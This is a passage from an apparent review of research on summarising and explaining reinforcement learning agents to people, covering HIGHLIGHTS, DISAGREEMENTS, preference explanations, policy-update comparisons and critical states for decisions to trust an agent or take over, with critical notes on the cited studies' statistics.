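The two experiments give little reason to expect that people who choose an agent from a misleading summary will feel unsure of their choice, although feeling unsure would make them safer. The table lists the pairs for which one method led to significantly more correct choices than another, and those for which it led to significantly higher confidence.

| Methods compared | More correct choices | Higher confidence |
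|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS over opening clips (first experiment) | All three pairs | 400 and 2,000; 200 and 2,000 |
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips (first experiment) | 400 and 2,000 | One of the other two pairs |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS (second experiment) | 200 and 400 | 200 and 400; 200 and 2,000 |
| HIGHLIGHTS over random clips (second experiment) | All three pairs together | None |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips (second experiment) | All three pairs together | 200 and 2,000 |

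In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS tripled the odds of a correct choice compared with random clips, but did not make people more confident. On the easiest pair, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did, without making them significantly more accurate. With the opening clips, however, accuracy and confidence were both lower on two of the three pairs.

The table is vague about one entry because the paper gives contradictory results for it. The paper reports that participants comparing the "low-difficulty" pair in the first experiment were significantly more confident with random clips (odds ratio 2.214), and then that they were significantly more confident with HIGHLIGHTS, again for the "low-difficulty" pair (odds ratio 2.3). It separately reports no difference for the medium pair, so one of these results presumably belongs to the 200- and 400-episode agents, but it is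 unclear which. The account of the second experiment also mislabels the medium pair, which gave the first experiment's only significant advantage over random clips, as the "difficult" one. Anyone citing the confidence result for a particular pair should therefore check it against the paper's chart of the ratings. Whichever result belongs to which pair, random clips made people more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did on one pair without making them significantly more accurate.

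Amir and Amir suggest that people feel confident because they see only a short summary and don't know what it leaves out. When five clips don't show the best agent hunting ghosts, a viewer can't tell that this behaviour has been left out. Amitai and Amir later found a similar pattern in Frogger. One kind of summary led to many more correct choices than another, with no significant difference in confidence.

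However, these comparisons are between groups of answers, and show only that a method which makes people more accurate doesn't reliably make them more confident. The published analyses don't test whether a person's confident answers are right more often than the same person's hesitant ones. People who use highlights may still have some sense of which of their own judgements are likely to be wrong, even though their overall confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the summary.

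### From a correct choice to knowledge of performance

Viewers picked the better agent from highlights, but the experiments did not test enough to show that highlights convey how well an agent performs.

Viewers can choose the better agent without knowing how much better it is. Someone who ranked all three Pac-Man agents correctly could still believe that the best one scores ten times as much as the worst, when it scores about 1.7 times as much. Amir and Amir did not ask participants to estimate scores or say how often each agent got caught. A ranking is enough for a buyer who has already decided to buy one of two robots, but not for someone deciding whether either robot should work unsupervised, because the better one may still be bad.

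The results also rest on only three agents. The best agent appears in two of the three pairs, so one impressive clip in its summary could decide both. Each agent seems to have had a single HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary that everyone saw, whereas the random clips could differ from person to person. The significance tests are therefore evidence that other viewers would probably react the same way to these summaries, but not that new agents, or even new summaries of the same agents, would give the same result. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so a method that made agents look better or worse purely by luck would still rank them correctly one time in six, however many people watched.

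Another limitation is that the agents differed only in training time. All three pursued the same reward and used the same seven numbers to describe each move, and the one that trained longest had visibly learned more. In that case, the agent that looks more skilful usually scores higher. This may not hold when an agent has a specific blind spot, like the Frogger agent with reduced perception of cars, or when agents pursue different goals. A driver who merges early and one who merges late may be equally competent, and a viewer who prefers the one that "went the way I would have" is then expressing a taste. Even with agents trained on the same reward, Amitai and Amir found that people struggled with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries when all the agents played Frogger reasonably well.

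Finally, the viewers were members of the public judging a simple and familiar game. A short tutorial can teach someone that eating ghosts is good and getting caught is bad, but not how to recognise a good treatment plan or a safe movement by a surgical robot. Specialists might do better in such a domain because they know what to look for, but they might also give too much weight to a single clip that matches a failure they have seen before. The 2018 experiments did not test this because they included no specialists.

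The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, when Pac-Man agents differ in training, lay viewers choose the better one more often from clips of important moments than from random clips. This still gives a developer who can show only a few clips a reason not to pick them at random.

### Later studies

The advantage of highlights over random clips has the best support. Amir and Amir tested it in two experiments, and the odds ratios, 2.38 and 3.06, agree in direction and roughly in size. In the combined data, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better for every pair. Huber and colleagues later compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with random summaries of their Atari Pac-Man agents, and Amitai and Amir cite that work as evidence of the same advantage.

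For a different game, Amitai and Amir report from a preliminary experiment, run before their main Frogger study, that HIGHLIGHTS summaries are useful for comparing agents that differ substantially in skill. Of the later studies, this is the closest to the original question. People had difficulty with Frogger agents of decent skill, so the two findings together suggest that the method works for large differences and becomes unreliable as the agents get closer in skill.

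*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a study that compared HIGHLIGHTS with clips sampled uniformly from the agents' recordings. It asked participants what each agent preferred instead of which agent was better. This question suits agents with different rewards, because people may not agree on which one is better.

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) ran a larger test in *SySLLM*, comparing HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with written summaries produced by a large language model. Their agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. One agent could see everything in front of it and succeeded in 93% of episodes, another could see only a 3-by-3 area and succeeded in 77%, and the third moved at random and never succeeded. Because the first two differed in what they could see, the study goes beyond agents that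 differ only in training time.

The 192 people left after exclusions each saw three summaries, either all videos or all texts, and matched each one to one of three short recordings of different agents. Both groups beat the one-in-three rate expected from guessing, and they did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. People can therefore recognise an agent from its highlights in a second kind of environment. But recognising an agent is easier than judging it, because a viewer can match a summary to a recording by a habit, such as always turning right at a wall, without knowing whether the habit helps or harms. Also, one of the three agents acted at random, which probably made it easy to tell apart from an agent heading straight for a key.

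The study also adds to the evidence that people's opinion of a summary is a poor guide to how well they can use it. In a separate task, 75.5% of participants thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. One complained that video was subjective because it left the interpretation to the viewer. Yet the written summaries did not make people significantly better at identifying the agents. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the video (p = 0.0008), but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.39).

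## Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately. Amitai and Amir argue that this makes it a weak tool for choosing between two competent agents. Both agents are likely to have their highest importance scores in the same situations, such as reaching the goal or escaping danger, and to take the same good action there. Suppose two self-driving cars both brake for a pedestrian and take the correct motorway exit, but one weaves between lanes for the rest of the journey. If the summaries show only the pedestrian and the exit, a buyer sees no difference between the cars.

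When separate summaries show different situations, the viewer doesn't learn what one agent would have done in the other's situation. Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm starts both agents from the same state and shows what each does next.

### Disagreement states

A *disagreement state* is a state in which two agents, with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, would take different actions:

$$\pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s).$$

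Whether two agents disagree in a state depends only on the actions they choose. They can put very different values on the state and still agree, as long as the same action has the highest Q-value for both. They can also disagree when the choice makes little difference. Amitai and Amir give the example of two agents heading for a spot diagonally up and to the right, where one goes up first and the other goes right first.

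Agents often disagree even when they were trained the same way. Gajcin and colleagues compared pairs of driving agents on a merging task. The agents in each pair had trained on the same reward for the same number of steps and drove almost optimally, yet each pair disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times in 1,000 episodes. An algorithm that shows five clips therefore has to rank the disagreements as well as find them.

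### Branching off and coming back

A large game has too many states to check them all, so DISAGREEMENTS searches for disagreements while the agents play. One agent, the *Leader*, controls the game while the other, the *Disagreer*, observes.

1. At every state, the algorithm looks up the action each agent would take.
2. If the actions differ, it records the state and lets the Disagreer continue alone for $h$ steps.
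3. It then restores the simulator to the disagreement state. The Leader takes its own action there, and the search goes on from the next state.
4. After ten games, the algorithm pairs each of the Disagreer's branches with the Leader's path from the same state, scores the pairs and keeps the best five.
5. The agents swap roles and the whole procedure runs again, which produces a second summary.

Amitai and Amir set $h$ to 5 in Frogger, with clips of 10 states, and to 10 in the highway simulation, with clips of 20 states. The finished clip shows both agents at once, each marked by a coloured rectangle. An example in *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) begins with two cars in the same position. The car in the red rectangle stays in the top lane, while the car in the black rectangle moves to the bottom lane.

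The roles have to be swapped because the Leader determines which parts of the game the search reaches. If the Leader is a car that prefers the right lane, the search will find few disagreements in the left lane.

Since the search resumes only one step after each disagreement, neighbouring states often produce nearly the same clip. The algorithm therefore rejects clips that begin or end at the same state as another clip. It also rejects clips that share more than three states in Frogger, or five on the highway, with a clip already chosen. Finally, it rejects a clip if both agents pass through the same second-to-last state, since by then their paths have rejoined.

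### Ranking disagreements by where they lead

The ranking uses both agents' Q-values, which may be on different scales. Amitai and Amir first rescale them so that each agent's lowest Q-value, over all states and actions, becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$Q_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{low}}}{Q_{\text{high}} - Q_{\text{low}}},$$

where $Q_{\text{low}}$ and $Q_{\text{high}}$ are that agent's lowest and highest Q-values.

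Suppose one agent's Q-values run from −200 to 800 and another's from −20 to 80. Rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1 turns both a value of 300 for the first agent and a value of 30 for the second into 0.5.

A single extreme value can distort the new scale. If one disastrous move gives an agent a lowest Q-value of −10,000, and its highest is 5,000, all its positive Q-values fall between 0.67 and 1. The agent's values for ordinary states are then almost equal, so the other agent's estimates largely decide the ranking.

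An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there. The algorithm adds the two agents' values, so that $V(s) = V^L(s) + V^D(s)$ lies between 0 and 2. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between the summed values of the two states that the agents have reached after $h$ steps:

$$Im = \left|V(s^{\pi_L}_{+h}) - V(s^{\pi_D}_{+h})\right|.$$

The table works through three invented cases. Each sum gives the Leader's value first and the Disagreer's second.

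| Disagreement | Leader's end state | Disagreer's end state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent ends up much better off | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Overtaking on the left or the right, then meeting again | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Each agent values only its own outcome | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0 |

Amitai and Amir look at the end states instead of the disagreement itself because of the overtaking case. In the preprint, they also described a measure called BetTY ("Better Than You"), which uses only the Q-values in the disagreement state. It divides each rescaled Q-value by the sum of the rescaled Q-values for all actions to get the agent's confidence in that action. For each agent, it then subtracts the confidence in the other agent's action from the confidence in its own, and adds the two differences. If one driver's confidence is 0.9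 for overtaking on the left and 0.1 for the right, and the other driver's is the reverse, BetTY gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 out of a possible 2, even though the two cars end up in the same place a few seconds later.

The last case in the table shows a drawback of adding the values together. Suppose one car gets ahead of a lorry while the other stays safely behind it, and each agent puts a high value on its own position and a low value on the other's. A buyer would want to see this, but the sums are equal, so the clip drops to the bottom of the ranking. Clips rank higher when both agents value the same outcome more highly. This is useful for finding the more skilful agent, but less useful for finding out what each agent prefers.

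The formula also ignores which agent did better in each disagreement. If the generally weaker agent did better in the five widest disagreements, the summary would show only those five.

### Frogger: choosing the better player

Amitai and Amir recruited 74 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one of the two methods. For each pair of the three Frogger agents introduced earlier, participants watched two videos and chose the better player. HIGHLIGHTS viewers saw one agent in each video, while DISAGREEMENTS viewers saw both agents in both videos, with the agents' roles swapped in the second.

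DISAGREEMENTS led to significantly more correct choices for all three pairs:

| Average scores of the agents | p-value | Gain in correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 and 55,000 | 0.000016 | 49 percentage points |
| 110,000 and 50,000 | 0.000017 | 49 percentage points |
| 55,000 and 50,000 | 0.018 | 24 percentage points |

The published paper shows the success rates only in a chart, but the preprint gives effect sizes of 0.488, 0.486 and 0.244. These are rank-biserial correlations, which for right-or-wrong answers equal the difference between the two groups' success rates. No success rate can exceed 100%, so HIGHLIGHTS viewers could have picked the best agent at most about 51% of the time in either comparison involving that agent. That is about the rate expected from guessing, even though this agent scores twice as much as the others.

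Amitai and Amir suspect a single clip was responsible. It showed the best agent's frog leaping back and forth between logs, and participants called the agent indecisive. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS clips compared the agents' paths instead. One wrote that the best agent was "making slightly stronger moves".

Some of the gain may come from how the videos presented the agents, not only from which moments they showed. DISAGREEMENTS viewers saw both agents on one screen, and because each agent appeared in both videos, they saw each one in ten clips instead of five. Amitai and Amir also slowed these videos down, because following two agents at once is demanding. A third group, watching both agents start from randomly chosen states, would have shown how much the choice of disagreements added.

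### Highway driving: recognising what an agent prefers

Because the highway agents learn from different rewards, Amitai and Amir asked 45 new participants which of two agents showed a particular trait more strongly, rather than which was better. They took the correct answers from the reward functions. Each participant used both methods, and each method paired the right-lane agent once with the distance-keeping agent and once with the clear-lane agent.

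DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the right-lane and distance-keeping agents (p = 0.014). Most of that advantage came from a coincidence in the HIGHLIGHTS summary. Every clip of the distance-keeping agent showed it in the rightmost lane, so viewers could easily mistake it for an agent that favoured that lane.

For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS happened to select some misleading clips. In these, the clear-lane agent had no other vehicles in its lane, so it drove faster than the right-lane agent and seemed to give distance less priority. On one of the two questions about this pair, participants did worse with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Amitai and Amir conclude that their method is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. However, with 45 participants, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the methods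 are equally good.

The reward functions are also an imperfect answer key. An agent rewarded for keeping its distance might often use the right lane because that lane is emptier. A viewer who said the agent prefers the right lane would describe its behaviour correctly but be marked wrong.

The participants had no clear favourite. Most found both methods equally helpful. Among the rest, more people thought DISAGREEMENTS was more helpful and had less irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch.

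The way DISAGREEMENTS ranks clips could explain the difference between the two studies. In Frogger, both agents pursue the same score, so they often value the same outcomes. On the highway, the clips that would best show opposite preferences are those whose values can cancel out when summed. Amitai and Amir did not test this explanation, and chance in the selection of clips may be enough to explain the results.

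### What DISAGREEMENTS requires

DISAGREEMENTS compares two agents at a time. A buyer choosing among ten agents would need 90 videos, two for each of the 45 pairs, instead of one summary video per agent. Amitai and Amir list comparisons of more than two agents as future work.

The algorithm needs both agents' Q-values, which the makers of competing products may not want to share. It also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. This is possible in a game like Frogger but not with a real patient, who cannot be returned to their condition before one drug to try another.

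Both agents must also be deterministic, always taking the action with their highest Q-value. If two agents shared a policy of choosing left or right with equal probability, they would pick different actions half the time, and the definition would count each difference as a disagreement. For such policies, the definition would have to compare action probabilities instead of single choices.

The method ranks the clips by the agents' own value estimates, and adding two estimates together doesn't correct an error that both agents make. If neither frog has learned that the river is dangerous, a path that leads into the water may score as well as one that leads to safety.

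Even with perfect values, the clips cover only the differences between the agents. If two agents both drive through red lights, they agree at every red light, so DISAGREEMENTS would never select a clip to show this dangerous behaviour.

### Turning disagreements into statements about preferences

Gajcin and colleagues collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir but produce a sentence instead of a video. Their method tries to keep only the disagreements that come from preference and discard those that come from a difference in ability. A disagreement has to meet three conditions, which use Q-values rescaled to between 0 and 1 for the comparisons of state value:

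1. Both agents are confident in their choice. The method converts each agent's Q-values into probabilities with softmax, takes the highest probability for each agent and requires the average of the two to exceed a threshold $\alpha$.
2. They value the disagreement state similarly: $|V_A(s_d) - V_B(s_d)| < \beta$.
3. After $k$ steps on their separate paths, each agent values its own end state about as highly as the other agent values its own: $|V_A(o_A) - V_B(o_B)| < \gamma$.

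The experiments used $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = \gamma = 0.1$ and $k = 10$. The cars on either side of the lorry would meet the third condition, because each agent values its own outcome at 0.9. The method can therefore keep a conflict that the last-state measure scores as zero. If one agent values its own outcome much less than the other agent does its own, the method treats the disagreement as a sign of lower ability and drops it.

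Gajcin and colleagues compared a merging agent with three others: a cautious agent trained to keep its distance, an agent trained the same way as the first, and one that had trained for a tenth as long and never properly learned to merge. They repeated the comparisons with four different weights on progress along the road. The table gives the number of disagreements classified as preferences, out of the total found.

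| Weight on progress | Against the cautious agent | Against an agent trained the same way | Against the undertrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The zero in the comparison with the cautious agent at a weight of 1 is also correct, because both agents merged the same way at that weight. At the higher weights they merged differently, and the method found a difference in preference each time.

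To describe the difference, the method applies a paired t-test, which checks for a consistent difference between matched values, to each feature of the end states of the remaining disagreements, such as speed or position. If the difference is significant, a template adds the feature to the explanation. For a cautious policy $A$ and a more aggressive policy $B$, the explanation was that $A$ "prefers states with x smaller, y smaller, h smaller, v smaller, u larger". Here $x$ is the position across the road, $y$ the distance along it, $h$ the heading, $v$ the speed and $u$ the steering angle. The cautious car is therefore slower, less far along and further from the right-hand lane it is trying to enter.

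A sentence like this doesn't depend on which five clips the viewer sees, and it could describe an agent with no visual display. But a reader has to know what the letters mean, and a list of separate features doesn't show that one car merges behind and the other in front. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people can use these explanations.

The thresholds also need care. With five actions, softmax applied to Q-values between 0 and 1 cannot give an action a probability above about 0.40, so a threshold of 0.8 makes sense only for the original Q-values. On that scale, an agent counts as more than 80% confident once the Q-value of its best action exceeds each of the others by about 2.8. A successful merge earns 1,000, so the confidence condition may exclude very little. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the choice of thresholds and hope to learn them automatically.

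The tests also do not include an agent that is confidently wrong. The undertrained agent is easy to recognise because it had hardly learned the task. But a well-trained agent that fails to notice some cars could be as confident as a careful driver and, until it crashes, rate its situation as highly. The method might then make a safety defect look like a preference for speed.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximates each policy with logical rules and compares policies by measuring the distance between their sets of rules. For two agents learning to work together, the distance shrank during training. In another environment, agents trained for the same task ended up with rules almost as far apart as those of agents on opposing sides. Similarly, Gajcin and colleagues found thousands of disagreements between identically trained driving agents.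 A developer can use the distance to choose which pairs of agents to examine, but it doesn't show what they do differently.

### Comparing an agent with its own update

Few researchers have extended these comparisons. The October 2026 version of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 29 works that summarise policies, and only two, one by Amitai and Amir and one by Gajcin and colleagues, compare one policy with another. Amitai adapted the idea to a single agent with "contrastive highlights", which show the path the agent chose beside the path it would have taken after another action, such as its second choice.

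In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) applied this approach to an agent before and after an update. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava and corrected its moves. The program then proposed the pre-trained policy that best matched the corrections. Participants saw the old and new policies side by side and either kept or rejected the update. Each participant went through this process five times.

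One group of participants saw both policies on the board where the participants had given their corrections, another saw them on a random board, and a third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards. Among the 280 participants included in the analysis, those who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly most often.

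The benefit was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, people who saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board again. Catching harmful updates matters because it is easy to accept updates by default. In the control group, 65% of updates improved the average score, so someone who accepted every update would usually be right but would never catch a harmful one.

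The study also helps to answer the question that the Frogger experiment left open. The random-board group also saw both policies side by side, but made significantly fewer correct choices than the group that saw the largest difference (p < 0.0001). The choice of situation therefore seems to matter, not just the side-by-side display. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the tests appear to treat each participant's repeated choices as independent. The test statistic reported for the comparison with the original-board group is 24,771, but groups of 73 and 62 people with one result each could produce at most 4,526.

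Seeing the original board again, by contrast, helped people judge whether the agent had improved on that board, and they rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent's behaviour. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

Solomon and colleagues chose the board by actual score, using a reward function that the participants knew. This avoids relying on the agents' own estimates, but it requires a reward function that captures what the user wants, which a buyer of a self-driving car doesn't have. A board with an extreme difference can be unrepresentative. If an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses five on an eighteenth, it is better on average, but the comparison will show the board where it lost.

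## Critical states and the decision to trust an agent or take over

After choosing an agent, a person still has to decide how far to rely on it. The owner of a self-driving car, for example, has to decide whether to ride in it at all and, if so, when to take the wheel. Huang and colleagues designed their method for these two decisions. Before using a robot, a person sees how it acts in its *critical states*, the states in which its policy strongly prefers one or a few actions to all the others. The usual alternative is a statistic, such as a million miles without an accident, which doesn't show where the car still drives badly.

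### Two definitions

One definition uses entropy. A state is critical if the entropy of the policy's action probabilities is below a threshold $t$:

$$C_\pi = \{\, s \mid H(\pi(\cdot|s)) < t \,\}.$$

The other uses Q-values: the highest minus the mean, the measure introduced earlier, has to exceed a threshold.

Huang and colleagues found the Q-value definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can have high entropy without behaving randomly. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command above 1 as 1, a policy that spreads its choices evenly between 1 and 3 has high entropy, but the car always turns as sharply as it can.

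### Why the agent's training matters

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to act randomly. If going left is worth 100 and going right is worth 99, a fully trained agent always goes left, just as it would if going right were worth 10. Every state then counts as critical under the entropy definition, so the definition can't show the viewer which states have a lot at stake.

Huang and colleagues therefore used *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for randomness as well as for doing the task. The agent maximises

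$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. The best policy for this objective picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ includes the future reward for randomness. With $\alpha = 10$, an agent facing values of 100 and 99 goes left 52% of the time. With values of 100 and 10, it goes left more than 99.9% of the time. The entropy is almost 1 bit in the first case and about 0.002 bits in the second, so a threshold can now separate them.

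With $\alpha = 100$, the randomness would make the same agent choose the action worth 10 instead of the one worth 100 about 29% of the time. A buyer also usually has to judge an agent that someone else has already trained. If that agent always takes its top action, only the Q-value definition can work, and that depends on accurate Q-values.

### Three errors a viewer can spot

Huang and colleagues assume that the viewer has her own idea of which states are critical, and that this may differ from one person to the next. Comparing her set with the agent's can reveal three kinds of error:

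- **False positive:** the agent treats a state as critical when it isn't. For example, a car considers it essential to slow down although the car in front is far away.
- **False negative:** the agent misses a critical state, such as a red light.
- **Incorrect action:** the agent treats the right state as critical but does the wrong thing there.

Any of the three could be a reason to reject the agent. A false positive usually does the least damage, since braking too early mostly wastes time. Huang and colleagues still count it as a sign that the agent has failed to learn something basic about the task. False negatives are the hardest to spot, because the viewer has to notice that something is missing.

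### The argument for taking over

Suppose the viewer finds no obvious error and puts the robot to work under her supervision. Huang and colleagues argue that every state it meets then falls into one of three cases:

| Does the supervisor consider the state critical? | Does the agent? | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Leave the agent alone, because the choice hardly matters |
| Yes | Yes | Leave the agent alone, because she has seen and approved what it does |
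| Yes | No | Take over immediately |

Without having seen the critical states, she could not tell the last two cases apart. She would be tempted to intervene in both.

The argument assumes that the supervisor knows the task. A supervisor who doesn't realise that a state is dangerous will do nothing. Huang and colleagues think people who supervise cars or factory robots probably have this knowledge, but that supervisors of more complex tasks are less likely to.

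It also assumes that she can infer from the few states she has seen which others the agent considers critical. In their driving study, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps, took the most critical 10%, sorted these 1,000 states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. A state's absence from the display is therefore weak evidence that the agent considers it unimportant. If a car stops for a pedestrian on a crossing, the passenger has to guess whether it would also stop for one who steps out between parked cars.

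Even when she guesses correctly, taking over may be unnecessary, because an agent can choose the right action in a state it rates as unimportant. The advice in the bottom row makes the most sense for maximum-entropy agents, which act almost at random when their estimated returns differ little between actions.

### Inferring what a summary leaves out

Experiments on how people generalise from examples give some reason to doubt the second assumption. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in states missing from its summary. One agent chose among four treatments in an HIV simulator, where the disease and drugs were disguised. The other moved around a grid of coloured tiles.

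The researchers made one kind of summary for viewers who look for a similar example and copy its action, and another for viewers who first infer the agent's goal. In the HIV task, people were right 45% of the time with the first kind and 33% with the second, compared with 25% for guessing. In the grid, people were right about 38% of the time with either kind, compared with 20% for guessing. The 20 people who described inferring the grid agent's goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described looking for similar examples.

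People were therefore better than chance but usually wrong, even though an algorithm had chosen the examples to make prediction easier. A supervisor needs to know whether the agent recognises a danger, not exactly what it will do, but she has the same difficulty deciding which of the examples she has seen resemble the current situation.

Critical states can also mislead when conditions change. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid. Viewers watched ten videos of the agent starting from that room, then saw it in a room from which it usually failed. They had to pick its real behaviour from three possible continuations, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. People who had seen random videos were right 4% of the time, and those who had seen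 the lowest-entropy states were right 14.6% of the time.

A plausible reason is that one of the wrong continuations always succeeded, and viewers who had seen a competent agent had no cause to expect failure. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. A third group saw the agent continue after another program had steered it to varied places, and was right 36.4% of the time. This was significantly better than the other groups but hardly better than guessing, and each group had only ten people. When other participants predicted only whether the agent would succeed, the three methods did not differ significantly.

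*Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction. Critical states help people understand a robot when there are many possible states, but if the robot will work in conditions unlike its training, states it would not normally visit are more useful to show.

### Pong: how people react to each error

Huang and colleagues tested how 72 people reacted to the three errors, using the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. A state is critical when the ball has almost reached the paddle. To control what people saw, the researchers assembled the sets of critical states by hand instead of taking them from trained agents.

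One of six groups saw a correct set of states, and four others each saw a set with one flaw: a false negative, a weak false positive, a clear false positive or an incorrect action. The sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy "wins in 95% of cases". Everyone then rated their trust in the agent and said whether they would take over in each of six states, two of which were critical.

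People who saw the agent take an incorrect action trusted it less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took over more often in some states, including one that was only weakly critical. False positives and false negatives did not significantly lower any of the ratings. People shown sets with these errors tended to take over more often in the critical states, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

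Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong is so simple that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt. A viewer who sees it return one difficult ball may assume it can return the others. The groups were also small, with about 12 people each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the weak reaction to false negatives is a problem for the takeover argument, which holds that the supervisor should step in when the agent has missed a critical state.

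People who saw the correct set didn't always behave as recommended either. Almost half still took over in a critical state, although they had watched the agent act correctly in a similar one. As a group, they tended to take over less often than people who had read only the win rate.

### Driving: two policies with similar crash rates

For their main study, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. One trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 time steps, and the other trained for 3,000 and crashed once per 640. The weaker policy crashed only about 9% more often, but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle. The car could steer but not brake, so many crashes were unavoidable for either policy, which helps explain why their crash rates were so close.

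Sixty people each saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states per policy, another saw ten random states, and a third watched one minute of continuous driving. The weaker policy's critical states included two false positives and tended to show simpler situations. Participants then rated how likely they were to take over in nine states, seven of them critical.

Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the weaker policy (p = 0.001). They also tended to trust the better policy more, but the differences were not significant, and the gap in trust did not depend significantly on what people had seen (p = 0.1). Similarly, in Pac-Man and Frogger, better summaries improved people's choices without reliably raising their confidence, so in all three cases a general rating was a poor substitute for asking people what they would do.

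The result supports using critical states to compare agents with similar averages. However, the test pooled all seven critical states, and the weaker policy failed in only some of them, so the result doesn't show that people intervened where the policy needed help. They may have formed a worse opinion of the policy and become more willing to take over everywhere.

Critical states also made people less inclined to take over from *either* policy than the other two kinds of footage did. This is desirable for the better policy but could be dangerous for the weaker one, because a passenger who relaxes after seeing ten critical states may be slower to intervene when the car can't handle a situation.

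### Choosing with money at stake

Participants in the Pong and driving studies lost nothing by trusting a bad agent, but those in Solomon and colleagues' study could earn less. They first accepted or rejected updates to a ball-collecting agent. At the end of the study, each participant chose whether to play the next round themselves or let the agent play it, and earned a bonus in proportion to the score.

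Handovers to the agent were most common among people who had seen the updates on the boards where the old and new policies differed most. The difference was significant compared with the random-board group (p = 0.02) but not with the other two groups (p = 0.068 and 0.078), even though the tests were one-sided. More handovers are an improvement only if people are trusting good agents. In this group, those who handed over had better agents than those who kept control (p = 0.006). The researchers found no such difference in the other groups.

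Most participants still rated the agent as worse than themselves. Solomon and colleagues deliberately made the task easy enough for people to spot the agent's mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether people would delegate as sensibly to an agent that plays better than they do.

### A good record with strange critical states

Huang and colleagues leave open whether anyone should trust a policy that performs very well in training but whose critical states look wrong. They suspect nobody should, because strange critical states suggest that the policy has not properly learned the task, so it will probably fail somewhere outside its training.

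An agent's importance scores may differ from a viewer's judgement even when its policy is good. The viewer may be wrong about what matters, especially if the agent is more skilled than she is. The agent's Q-values may also be inaccurate for bad actions that it never takes, which distorts the importance scores without affecting its play in its usual environment. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* describes a Pong agent that averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, although its neural network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations.

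That agent doesn't refute the hunch, which concerns unfamiliar environments. The agent in the four-room grid failed when it started in a new room, but this doesn't confirm the hunch either, because Frost and colleagues did not ask whether its critical states had looked wrong beforehand. None of these studies tested the hunch directly. A direct test would take many agents with equally good records, have experts count the errors in their critical states, and then check whether the agents with more errors fail more often in changed conditions.

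For now, the sensible response depends on the type of error. A wrong action in a critical state is a failure in itself, whatever it shows about the agent's understanding. A false positive is more ambiguous, so a developer could test the agent in similar situations before rejecting it.

Plausible critical states are not enough to establish safety either. In the shooting game Beamrider, the same researchers checked how often the moment just before an agent was destroyed fell within the 5% of moments its own scores ranked as most critical. It did in 47% of losses for one agent and 22% for another. Both figures are well above the 5% expected by chance, but a supervisor who watched only the top 5% would miss more than half of the losses and have just one time step to react to the others.

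### Summaries made for takeover decisions

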